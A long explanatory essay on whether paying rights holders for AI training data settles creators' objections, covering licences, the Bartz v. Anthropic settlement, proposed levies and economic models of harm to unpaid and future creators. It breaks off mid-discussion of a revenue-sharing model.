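# What paying rights holders for AI training data leaves unanswered: harms to third parties, future creators and shared culture

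## What does paying the owners of training data settle?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing works. Many of those works are under copyright, and many developers used them without asking. Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits in the United States alone, and developers increasingly pay for the works they use. The money goes to rights holders, the people or companies that own the copyright. The rights holder is often a publisher, record label or film studio rather than the person who made the work.

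Most public argument has been about whether developers must pay for training data and how much. A separate question is which objections to training are resolved once they pay, and which remain. Answering it requires knowing what training does with a work, what copyright protects, and how the payments differ.

### How training uses works

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses language models to explain training. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Developers then run text through the network in small units called tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). At each point, the network computes the probability of every possible next token. The training program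 compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. One of the Office's examples is a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few", and does the same for each later word in the passage.

These small corrections, repeated over enough text, produce a model that can plausibly continue almost any passage, including new ones. Image and music generators work on similar principles. In one common method, developers add random noise to captioned images and train the network to predict the noise. The trained network can then produce a new image from just noise and a caption.

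The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion told the Office they had trained it on two billion image-caption pairs, and a language model that Google researchers described in 2022 was trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books. Meta argued to the Office that because a single work is such a small share of the training data, any fair royalty for it would be "incredibly small". The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, replied that developers spend billions on engineering and computing power, and asked why writing should be the one input they get free.

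### What copyright covers, and who holds it

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work, with some exceptions. It covers expression, such as the sentences of a novel, the melody of a song or the lines and colours of a drawing, but not ideas, facts, genres or styles. Anyone may write a locked-room mystery that imitates a living author's short, dry style, as long as they do not copy that author's text.

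Copyright usually belongs first to the person who makes the work, but someone else often ends up owning it. Novelists and songwriters sign rights over to publishers, and under American law an employer owns the copyright in what its staff create as part of their jobs. A recorded song normally has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording, often with different owners. An illustrator who has published pictures for twenty years may own the rights to few of them.

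Developers copy works to assemble and process training data, so training falls within the owner's exclusive rights unless an exception applies. In the United States the main possible exception is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. The Copyright Office expected some training to qualify, particularly for research and analysis. It thought that using vast numbers of works commercially to generate competing material went beyond the established limits of fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes lawsuits that could decide the matter for music, which were still running in August 2026. So developers who pay today sometimes do so because they need permission, and sometimes only in case they turn out to need it.

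### Three forms of payment

The most familiar form of payment is the negotiated licence, in which a developer pays a rights holder a fee for permission to use a work. NPR notes that the music business has worked this way for most of a century: anyone who wants a song for a film asks the owner and pays. Rob Kelly, who tracks agreements between publishers and AI companies, had logged 99 of them by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The Copyright Alliance keeps its own list and, in *AI Licensing* (2025), calls these markets "robust and expanding". The Alliance represents rights holders and has a stake in that description, because a working licence market weakens the argument that developers had no practical way to pay.

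Some licences cover a single owner's catalogue, but an organisation can also license the rights of many owners collectively, which avoids thousands of separate negotiations. Yahoo became the first licensee of one such collective scheme in November 2026. The scheme's payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses, how the product uses it, and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). These are payments for using content in answers, and they fit a wider trend in which, The Media Copilot reports, publishers' deals are becoming less likely to cover training.

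A settlement comes later, after the developer has used the works and the owner has sued. The developer pays and the owner drops the claim, as happened between Anthropic and a class of book authors. Settlements and licences can be hard to tell apart. For example, the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists this deal among the many agreements and lawsuits between news publishers and AI companies.

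The remaining form of payment is a charge fixed by law. India's government published the most sweeping proposal in December 2025, and the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) summarises it. Developers would gain a legal right to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and no owner could opt out. Once a developer began selling its product, it would owe a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue. A government-designated non-profit would collect the money and share it among creators, including those who belong to no copyright society. The plan has since stalled. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared a second paper promised for February.

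The European Parliament is also dissatisfied with leaving everything to private deals. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. The Parliament judged existing law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and recommended a supplementary legal framework. The U.S. Copyright Office instead advised letting the licensing market develop. If that market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office preferred extended collective licensing, under which an organisation negotiates for a whole class of owners but any owner may withdraw.

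### Asking first and paying afterwards

The standard way to describe how these arrangements differ comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), a law review article on pollution, accidents and land. The article points out that once the state has decided somebody is entitled to something, the state must also decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or destroy the thing without consent if they pay an amount set by a court or other public body. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it.

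A negotiated licence is an example of a property rule, while India's proposal is a nearly pure liability rule. Settlements have features of both. Both sides sign freely, but the use has already happened, so the owner can bargain only over its price. Calabresi and Melamed observed that people settle accident cases before trial largely because a court would otherwise set the damages for them.

A liability rule takes away an owner's power to say no, but it can allow a beneficial sale that holdouts would otherwise block. Calabresi and Melamed's best-known illustration is Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A nearby town of 100,000 people wants the land for a park, and each resident would pay $100, or $10 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale. But any owner who suspects that the town would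 pay $2 million more than the parcels are worth to their owners has a reason to hold out for part of the difference. If enough owners do so, the total price passes $10 million and the sale fails. If the state set the value and compelled the sale, the park would go ahead.

Developers make a related argument about training data, and at least one court has accepted it. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the Delhi High Court held that language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. The analogy with Guidacres is imperfect because a missing parcel in the middle makes a park much worse, while a developer can usually leave out a novelist who refuses to license without noticeably affecting the model. The stronger reason for a liability rule here is the cost of finding millions of owners,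 many of them anonymous, and bargaining with them for permissions worth very little each.

A liability rule gives up any way of knowing how much the thing meant to its owner. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a landowner who insists on $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000. That owner may be bluffing or may be attached to the place, and an official valuing the land cannot tell which. Some writers would refuse to license at any ordinary price, and others attach conditions that have nothing to do with money. The digital-rights group SFLC.in raises both points against the Indian plan in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*. It objects that creators would lose control of their work, with no way to opt in or out, and that a blanket licence ignores programmers who share code freely on condition that others share in turn.

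An owner has a claim to be asked and a claim to a share of what the use earns. A licence agreed beforehand can satisfy both. A fee set by law can satisfy the claim to a share if the rate is fair, but it overrides the claim to be asked. A settlement pays the share late. It cannot undo the failure to ask, but an owner who signs it waives that complaint. Many owners want only to be asked and paid. Ron Gubitz, who directs the Music Artists Coalition, told NPR that his members are not against AI and that consent, compensation and clarity about how developers use their work would let them make agreements.

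### Why payment might be enough

The case for treating payment as enough is easiest to see in a model whose developer licensed every copyrighted work used to train it. Such models exist. Getty Images says it trained its image generator only on licensed content and makes recurring payments to the copyright owners whose content it used, and the organisation Fairly Trained certifies models that use no copyrighted work without a licence. Suppose every licensor read and understood the contract and was content with the price. Then both sides are better off by their own judgment, because each licensor preferred the money to the power to refuse and the developer preferred the works to the money.

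A creator who hasn't licensed her work to the developer loses no rights when others license theirs. The developer copied nothing of hers, and she can still sell, withhold or license her work. The model may produce pictures in her genre, but copyright leaves genres and styles open to everyone, and she learned her own trade on those terms. Letting her block the deal would give her a say over other people's property. A novelist who wanted to license her old books would then need the consent of every other novelist. Nobody accepts that principle elsewhere in the arts, where a songwriter can place a song in a film without the consent of the songwriters who lose the spot. Licence fees may even help creators outside the deal. Several groups told the U.S. Copyright Office that the income gives people a reason to make new work.

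This is a strong argument, and anyone who thinks payment leaves something unsettled has to say which step fails. The step most likely to fail is the one from "no one else's rights were touched" to "no one else has grounds to object", because a deal can respect every right that copyright grants and still leave outsiders worse off.

Economists call a deal's harm or benefit to people outside it an external effect. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a man sells his land to a polluter. Both are satisfied, but the neighbours' land loses value. The neighbours could in theory pay the man not to sell, but there are many of them, and each is tempted to let the others pay. The state might then tax the sale by the amount of the harm, or forbid it if the harm plainly exceeds the polluter's gain. Calabresi and Melamed add that some harms can't be acceptably measured in money, and in those cases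 the state must choose between ignoring the harm and barring the sale.

A price effect is an external effect that works only through prices and demand. Music streaming is an example. According to NPR, the services pool their subscription revenue and divide a portion of it by plays. Say the pool is $10,000 for a million plays, and a band with 10,000 of them receives $100. If AI-generated tracks then add another million plays and no new subscribers join, the band receives $50, though it has lost no listeners. The new tracks shift $50 from the band to others without making its songs any worse, whereas smoke damages the neighbour's land itself. Many economists regard such losses as ordinary competition. Some copyright lawyers call this market dilution and argue that large numbers of competing works can count as harm to authors even when nothing is copied.

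Four kinds of objection may therefore remain even if every owner is paid fairly. Some creators may complain that the money never reaches them, because they own nothing or because nobody made them an offer. Working writers, musicians and illustrators may object to the licensed product's effect on the market for creative work. People who have not yet begun to create have no works to license and may find fewer openings when they start. The fourth objection concerns cultural variety, a shared good that people can only enjoy together and that nobody owns a share of to sell. People often raise these objections on behalf of a whole group, such as illustrators, when some of its members have already accepted payment. Whether the objection still stands in that case is a further question.

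## Which creators does the money never reach?

Creators go unpaid for several unrelated reasons. Many made work that somebody else owns. Some own their work but did not meet a formal condition, such as registering it in time. Others gave their work away, or posted it on a platform whose terms let the platform sell access to it. A few turn the money down, and some made work that no developer ever used. Sharing the money out better would help only some of these people. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest in American copyright history, has left people unpaid for almost all of these reasons.

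### What Anthropic agreed to pay

In 2024, the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. In the ruling that led to the settlement, the judge held that buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans was fair use, according to *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. He did not extend that ruling to downloading pirated copies, and would have sent that part of the case to trial.

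The money therefore pays for the downloading. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released language model on the pirated files. An author whose book Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on receives nothing for the training.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,109 each before fees and expenses. By mid-April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works. The judge allowed the authors' lawyers $101.6 million, about a third of what they first requested. After fees and expenses, $3,127.28 remains for each claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). That is more than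 the average before fees and expenses because the money for unclaimed works goes to the owners who filed claims. The most common award in copyright cases is $750 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 when the infringement is wilful.

Most authors with a publisher will have to share the settlement payment. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* (2025), from SFWA, the American association of science fiction and fantasy writers, explains that author and publisher each take half by default, because most publishing contracts divide the proceeds of infringement cases that way. An author's half comes to about $1,560. Authors who published the book themselves, or who have taken back their rights, keep everything. Educational books have no default, so the shares depend on each contract. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026)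 reports that the association, which is not a party to the case, complained to the court in October 2026, alleging that the procedure for disputed claims was confusing and favoured publishers.

The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70 per cent of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The rest will follow after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, and owners who still disagree about how to split the award for a work will be paid in a later round. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that authors were starting to receive $2,203.56 per work. Two law firms left out of the fee award are appealing against it, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

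### Owners who missed a formal condition

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Writer Beware reports that about 40 per cent of the seven million files were duplicates and that millions of works had no registration at all. Removing the duplicates leaves about 4.2 million files, a few of them empty or corrupt. The list of eligible works covers roughly one in nine of the 4.2 million.

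The conditions have a legal purpose. Copyright begins as soon as someone writes a work down, but under American law only owners who registered in time can claim statutory damages, which are set sums awarded without proof of loss. Limiting the class to these owners let the lawyers press the same claim for nearly half a million books at once. Eight Italian publishing houses were among those who asked the court to widen the list. Judge Martínez-Olguín refused, pointing out that owners of works outside it keep all their claims.

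Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that some people outside the settlement have already sued. For most of the others, the right to sue is probably worth very little. Without a timely copyright registration, an author would have to prove what she lost, or what Anthropic gained, from one unauthorised copy of one book, and few lawyers would take such a case.

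Many of these authors were not at fault. European writers had no reason to register their books, since no European country requires it. In the United States, contracts often require the publisher to register the book, but authors learned through the settlement that many publishers had not. Macmillan has promised affected authors the sum they would otherwise have received, and it seems to be the only publisher to have done so, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The same post quotes a clause under which Anthropic would have paid $3,000 for each work on the list beyond the first 500,000. At that rate, another million books would have cost it $3 billion.

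### Makers who own nothing

The settlement pays copyright owners, and an author who has signed her rights over to a publisher in return for royalties still counts as a "beneficial owner" and can claim. A translator who accepted a flat fee does not, and Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) advises that such a translator will receive nothing even if the translation is on the list. If two translators did equally good work on two novels in 2015, one for a lump sum and the other for a slightly smaller sum and a one per cent royalty, only the second could claim, because of a royalty clause that neither can have chosen with AI in mind.

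Audiobook narrators usually get nothing. When a publisher commissions a book as work for hire, the law treats the publisher as the author, so it collects the whole award. Writers with a story in an anthology received conflicting advice. The Authors Guild thought they would probably get nothing, while SFWA, with help from the authors' lawyers, said a contributor who earns royalties might qualify.

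Session musicians, who play on recordings for a fee, have a similar problem when record labels license those recordings to AI companies. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group. Both had settled with Udio, which makes an AI music generator, and Warner had also settled with Udio's rival Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* reports the union's argument that licensing recordings to AI companies is a "new use" under its collective agreement, and that the labels neither paid nor credited the players. The union, which has 70,000 members, says the labels kept the "significant compensation" they received, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. It filed an amended complaint on 24 July, described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’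 union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The allegations rest on a promise in a union contract, so the musicians' claim does not depend on owning the recordings.

Screenwriters usually own none of the characters they write for a studio. On 11 December 2025 Disney (2025) announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in Sora, a video generator, and invest $1 billion in the company. The licence allowed OpenAI to depict the characters, but Bleeding Cool reported that Disney said OpenAI could not train on them.

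The Writers Guild, the screenwriters' union, wrote to its members the same day, accusing OpenAI and other companies of having already trained on stolen libraries of members' work (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal*, 2025). The guild's leaders wrote that Disney's deal with OpenAI "appears to sanction its theft of our work" and hands the value of that work to a technology company. They promised to ask Disney how much users' videos would draw on members' writing.

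There turned out to be no money to share. Disney was to receive stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and no cash fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). OpenAI dropped Sora in March 2026, and the partnership ended with it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites a source who said that no money had changed hands. A share of the proceeds might have met the guild's complaint about value, but it's harder to see how it would have met the complaint that the studio was making peace with a company that, in the guild's view, had robbed the writers.

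### Work that people gave away

Volunteers wrote a good part of the text that language models learn from. Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write, but license it free of charge to anyone who credits the source and releases adapted versions on the same terms, so nobody owes them a fee. They can complain only if a developer ignores those conditions, and whether the conditions apply to training is disputed.

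Open-source programmers are in much the same position. In 2022 a group of them sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant that they said reproduced their code without the notices their licences require. A licence fee would not restore those notices, or the sharing in return that some of the licences also require.

People who post on Reddit keep their copyright, but under the site's terms they give the company a royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. In 2024 Reddit told prospective shareholders that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. The people who wrote the posts have no right to any of that money, which would come to about two dollars each if divided evenly among 100 million users.

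Open-access books, which anyone may read for free, can still qualify for the Bartz money if they meet the other conditions, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025). So a historian who put a monograph online for free may share in an award of about $3,000. A Wikipedia editor who wrote just as much about the same war, also without expecting payment, cannot claim because they have no book with an ISBN and a registration.

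### Creators who refused, or could not

In Bartz, 350 valid opt-out requests covered 1,802 works. Some of the authors who opted out then sued Anthropic and other developers for up to $150,000 per work, so rejecting the settlement did not always mean giving up on payment. Objectors instead asked the court to order the deletion of AI models, or to stop Anthropic training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that such requests went beyond what the settlement could provide, though Anthropic must destroy the pirated files.

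Owners also had to act to refuse the settlement. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that American law lets a few representatives agree to a settlement that binds a whole class, including people who took no part. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to leave the class on 30 June 2026, but the judge held him to the February deadline because the administrator had mailed several notices to his address. The owners of tens of thousands of unclaimed works gave up their legal claims by doing nothing and received no payment.

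Some creators never get the chance to refuse a licensing deal. On 22 June 2026 a coalition of 31 music organisations, coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), published an open letter to record labels and music publishers. The signatories say that major companies are writing to artists and songwriters to tell them they are in AI deals by default, and that new contracts include AI clauses as standard. They ask in EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* that creators give specific consent to each use and be free to "say no without fear of penalisation". They also want a fair share of the income, and disclosure of how the creator, label and AI company divide it.

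They argue that labels do not own everything they are licensing. An artist who has signed away a recording may still hold moral rights, performers' rights and the right to control the use of her voice and image.

IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide, replied that its members had sued infringers and created licences that return revenue to artists. Music Business Worldwide, which published the reply, noted that Billboard had found AI training clauses appearing in record contracts that April, particularly in Germany and France. The signatories named no label in their letter and gave no count of the artists affected, so the scale of the practice is hard to judge. Labels could add that their artists signed contracts letting them sell recordings in new ways, and that asking every performer on every track for consent would prevent most deals. But the signatories' first demand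 was consent, and IFPI's reply was mainly about revenue.

### People who only feared being used

A writer whose books never reached a pirate library or any other training collection has nothing to license or settle. She may still have spent years expecting her books to end up in one. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought such expectations mattered. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why a society should not let people violate one another's rights as long as they fully compensate their victims, by which he means leaving them no worse off than if nothing had happened.

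Part of Nozick's answer is that some people's fear would go uncompensated. If the law let anyone break your arm for a fair price, you would be afraid even knowing you would be paid. An attacker would compensate the person he injured, but not everyone else who was afraid. He couldn't sensibly pay them too, because their fear comes from the law allowing attacks in general rather than from any single attack. Nozick takes this as a reason to prohibit such acts, not merely put a price on them.

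The argument applies only to acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. If the law let a neighbour take your garden chair and leave you its price, you would probably not be afraid. Nozick was willing to consider allowing such acts with payment afterwards, at least where asking first would cost more. He still worried that someone who takes first and only compensates the owner for the loss keeps all the gain that the two would have shared in a bargain.

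Nozick's example of the broken arm fits the Bartz settlement poorly. He describes a law that allows an act for a price, but the settlement, as the Authors Guild points out, gives Anthropic no right to use pirated books in future. Anthropic also downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022 without telling anyone, so few authors can have dreaded it beforehand. Finally, Nozick supposes that every actual victim receives compensation, yet Anthropic took the books of most of the authors who went uncompensated. They were left out because they had no copyright registration.

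The argument is stronger against a regular practice of using work first and paying later. If developers can expect to settle for an amount their investors will accept, the settlement starts to work like a fee for use. A novelist who would hate to have her books in a model then has reason to worry each time she publishes, and she may never learn whether they were used. Authors can search Library Genesis for their titles, for example, but Writer Beware knows of no way to search Pirate Library Mirror. India's proposed levy would come closest to Nozick's case, because the law would permit the use beforehand.

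Under a reliable levy, creators who object to training only because it is unpaid would have little left to fear, though they would lose the chance to bargain. Those who object at any price would still have plenty to fear. Nozick's argument also covers only acts that violate someone's rights. If higher courts agree that training on a lawfully bought book is fair use, then on his account nobody would owe a writer anything for her fear of it, even if that fear is well founded, just as nobody owes a grocer for his fear of a supermarket opening across the road.

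### Which gaps a better share-out could close

Missing registrations are the easiest problem to fix, because the owners exist, the books can be identified from the files, and Anthropic had agreed a price for extra works. A fund that accepted any reasonable proof of authorship could pay most of these owners, at a cost in the billions.

Flat-fee translators, staff writers and session musicians have nothing to license, but the owners of the work they made were paid for it, and the credits often show who made it. A contract can require the owner to pass on part of the money, and the musicians' union says its agreement already does this. A better division of the money could therefore close this gap too, but the makers would have to win it through bargaining or legislation, since copyright gives them no claim.

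A fund could send volunteers and forum users small sums if it could find them. Most own what they wrote, but they have already licensed it for free, and a two-dollar payment will not get them credited or make a developer share its code. Creators who refuse to license their work for training often own it beyond dispute and could take the money, but they want the power to stop the use.

Creators whose work no developer used for training get no share of licence fees, however the fees are divided, because they own none of the training data. A government could still pay them from a levy, but it would need a reason other than ownership. The most likely reason is competition, since a writer can lose commissions to a model that was not trained on any of her work.

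## How can licences that are each worth signing leave creators worse off together?

A creator decides only whether to license her own works, but the competition she faces from a model depends on everyone's works. Each creator can therefore improve her own position by signing a licence, yet all of them can end up poorer than if nobody had signed. This can happen even when every contract is honest and every signer understands it.

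### A thousand illustrators and one developer

Suppose a developer offers each of n illustrators a fee f for permission to train an image generator on her pictures. Each licence makes the generator slightly better, which costs every illustrator, including the one who signs, an amount c in lost work.

If k other illustrators have signed, an illustrator who refuses loses kc, while one who signs ends up with f − (k + 1)c. Signing leaves her better off by f − c, however many others sign, so she should sign whenever the fee is more than c. Yet if all n illustrators reason this way, each ends up with f − nc. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

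If 1,000 illustrators are each offered $5,000 for a licence, and each licence signed costs every illustrator $20 in commissions, each signer gains $4,980 from her own decision. But if everyone signs, each receives $5,000 and loses $20,000 in commissions, which leaves her $15,000 worse off than if nobody had signed. At any fee between $20 and $20,000, each illustrator would be willing to sign, and all of them would end up poorer.

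The developer may not need a licence from every illustrator. If 200 licences are enough, each illustrator loses $4,000 in commissions. The 200 who sign end up $1,000 ahead each, while the other 800 lose a total of $3.2 million without having agreed to any deal.

These sums leave out the people who use the generator. Some get a picture for less than an illustrator would have charged, others get one they could never have afforded, and their gains may exceed what the illustrators lose. So the example shows that illustrators lose, but not that society as a whole does, and it doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged them. The $20 is also made up, and nobody can find the real figure by reading a contract.

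### Why the fee need not cover the damage

The general theory comes from Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*. In Segal's model, one party makes public offers to many others, and each person's welfare depends on the deals that everybody makes. To get a signature, the party making the offers must leave the signer at least as well off as she would be if she alone refused:

u_i(x) − t_i ≥ u_i(0, x_−i)

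Here x lists everyone's trades and t_i is what person i pays, which is negative if she receives money. The right-hand side is her welfare if she makes no trade while everyone else makes theirs.

An illustrator who refuses to sign still has to sell her work in a market damaged by the other 999 licences, so the developer only has to pay her for the damage her own licence does to her. In the example, $21 would be enough.

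Suppose each licence is worth $6,000 to the developer, who pays a fee of $5,000 and so gains $1,000. But each licence costs the 1,000 illustrators $20,000 in total, so the developer and the illustrators together lose $14,000 for every licence signed. Competition from other developers could push the fee up towards $6,000, but that is still far less than the illustrators' $20,000 loss.

Segal proves a general version of this. Pursuing profit leads to the best outcome for all the contracting parties together when deals don't affect people who stay out, but when deals harm those people, the parties trade too much, or at best the right amount. One of Segal's cases is a monopolist who pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. If enough of them promise, the rival never opens, and customers who refused the money pay the monopoly price too. Their loss comes through prices, so the mechanism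 doesn't depend on physical damage such as smoke.

The proof that there is too much trade assumes that people trade in equal units and that only the total matters. This doesn't fit novels and drawings, because a developer may want one illustrator's archive far more than another's. Segal also measures efficiency only for the people who could sign, which leaves out the people who use an image generator. Segal warns in a footnote that this measure has no moral force where deals affect outsiders such as consumers.

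Segal also considers offers that depend on how other people reply. A developer might promise to go ahead only if all 1,000 illustrators accept. Each illustrator would then turn down $5,000, knowing that her refusal would cancel the scheme. But with so many people, at least one reply is likely to get lost. Segal shows that even a small chance of losing each reply can be enough to stop any one person's answer from affecting whether the scheme goes ahead.

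### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

Prices can fall further when the things on sale resemble one another. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show this for personal data in *Too Much Data*. A platform wants to predict what its users are like, and the users would prefer some privacy. If two users are alike, the platform can learn a good deal about the second from the first user's data. The second user then has less privacy left to protect and will sell her data cheaply. Her data in turn reveal more about the first user, who also has to accept a lower price.

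The paper's formula for two users shows how large the drop can be. Each user would lose v if the platform knew everything about her. If the two have nothing in common, the platform must pay v/2 for either one's data, because the data are noisy and reveal only half of what there is to know. As the two become identical, the price falls to v/6 each. The platform can then buy both users' data for v/3, less than the v/2 it would pay if it bought from only one of them.

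People who value their privacy highly can lose it without selling anything, because others like them have sold their data. Acemoglu and colleagues find that closing the data market would sometimes raise total welfare, and that competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

They assume that the data already exist and that the harm comes from what the platform learns about people. Authors, however, publish books because they want people to know what is in them, and the harm to them is lost sales. Part of the reasoning still applies. If a model has already learned to write cosy mysteries from other people's books, licensing her own will cost a mystery writer almost no further sales, so she has little reason to hold out for a high fee.

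Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an intermediary that transforms each user's data to remove information about other users. This remedy would work less well for creative works, because removing everything a mystery novel has in common with other mysteries would leave little to license.

### What one book adds to a training set

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag (2025) estimates in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce that many at its usual rate. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 115 million of that training data. Sag, a copyright scholar, concludes that the marginal contribution of any one work is approximately zero.

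A work's marginal value is what the developer would lose by leaving it out and keeping all the rest, and it can be far below the average value. Suppose any 500 of 1,000 mystery novels would teach a model the genre as well as all 1,000 would, and learning the genre is worth $10 million to the developer. The average novel is then worth $10,000. But the developer can drop any single novel and lose nothing, so the marginal value of each is zero. A developer who negotiates with authors one at a time has no reason to pay more than marginal value, and so can gain the full $10 million in value while paying almost nothing.

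Finding and signing up each author also costs money, so most will probably get no offer. Sag argues that licensing is worthwhile only with companies that hold clear rights to large collections.

Some works may be exceptions. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) represent works as points in a space and ask which outputs a model could no longer produce if one work were missing from its training set. If strikingly unusual works are rare enough, then as the collection grows, the model can produce almost any output in several ways, and dependence on any single work disappears. If unusual works appear more often than that, some outputs may still depend on a particular work however large the collection becomes. An author whose work has no near neighbours would therefore have some bargaining power, if the developer wants what only she can supply.

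### Strong rights and weak incentives

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models how payment affects what people go on to create, which neither Segal nor Acemoglu and colleagues examine. In the model, creators have full rights over their work, the AI firm must pay for what it uses, and bargaining costs nothing, but creators still put in too little effort.

Each creator's work is an imperfect version of the best possible answer to a user's request, written as s_i = X + ε_i + β_iη. X is the best answer, and ε_i is the creator's own error, which she can reduce by working harder. η is a convention or prejudice that creators share to different degrees. β_i measures how strongly η affects a creator's work, so it is near zero for an original creator and high for a conventional one. A single AI firm sets each creator's price per unit of effort and earns more the closer it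 can get to X by combining everyone's work.

Doubling a creator's effort quadruples what it costs her. To get more effort, the firm must pay a higher price for every unit, including those it was already getting, so it always pays twice the creator's cost. It therefore buys less effort than would be best for the firm and the creators together.

For an original creator, each extra unit of effort is as useful as the last, and the firm buys only half the best amount. For a crowd of conventional creators, extra effort soon becomes less useful, because better workmanship can't remove the slant they all share. The best amount is then only a little more than the firm buys, which is about 79 per cent of it in a very large crowd. So an original writer who ought to spend 100 hours on a piece spends 50, while a conventional one who ought to spend 10 spends about 8.

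Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. The original writer may well get a higher rate than others, but it falls further short of what would bring out her best work. They also argue that a good model can spoil the training data for the next one, because creators' work becomes more alike as they rely on the current model.

*Market Design for AI*, a January 2026 draft by Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, attributed the shortfall in effort partly to the similarity between works. In the draft's simplest case, N creators make errors with correlation ρ, and the firm pays 1/(2(1 + (N − 1)ρ)) per unit of quality. With 1,000 creators, the price is 0.5 if their errors are uncorrelated and about 0.005 if the correlation is 0.1.

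But in the same algebra, creators supply exactly half the best amount of quality, whatever the level of correlation. Similar works do add less, so low fees for them do not by themselves show that the market has failed. The July version drops the claim and attributes the shortfall to the firm's power as the only buyer.

The model's largest gap is that it leaves out readers. Creators can sell only to the AI firm, so they make no effort if the firm can take their work for free. But a novelist who earns $30,000 from readers is unlikely to write worse books because a licence pays $100 when it should pay $200. The result fits people who write or draw specifically for training data, and it would matter more widely if AI firms became creators' main customers. Originality is also valuable in the model only because original work avoids errors that other works share, an assumption that suits reference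 articles better than poems.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once. The firm would pay a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with creators' effort, and the intermediary would divide the money according to what each creator adds to the total value. They assume the intermediary knows everyone's contribution, and they call the design a benchmark, not a finished policy. The January draft adds that if creators vote on how to divide the money, the conventional majority may vote to abolish any bonus for originality.

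### A share of revenue instead of a fee

Creators can be better off if their payments grow as they lose sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside an AI generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the platform keeps all the AI revenue, the weaker creator stays only while her sales cover her costs, and when she leaves, the platform loses her training data. To keep her, the platform holds down the price of human-made pictures.

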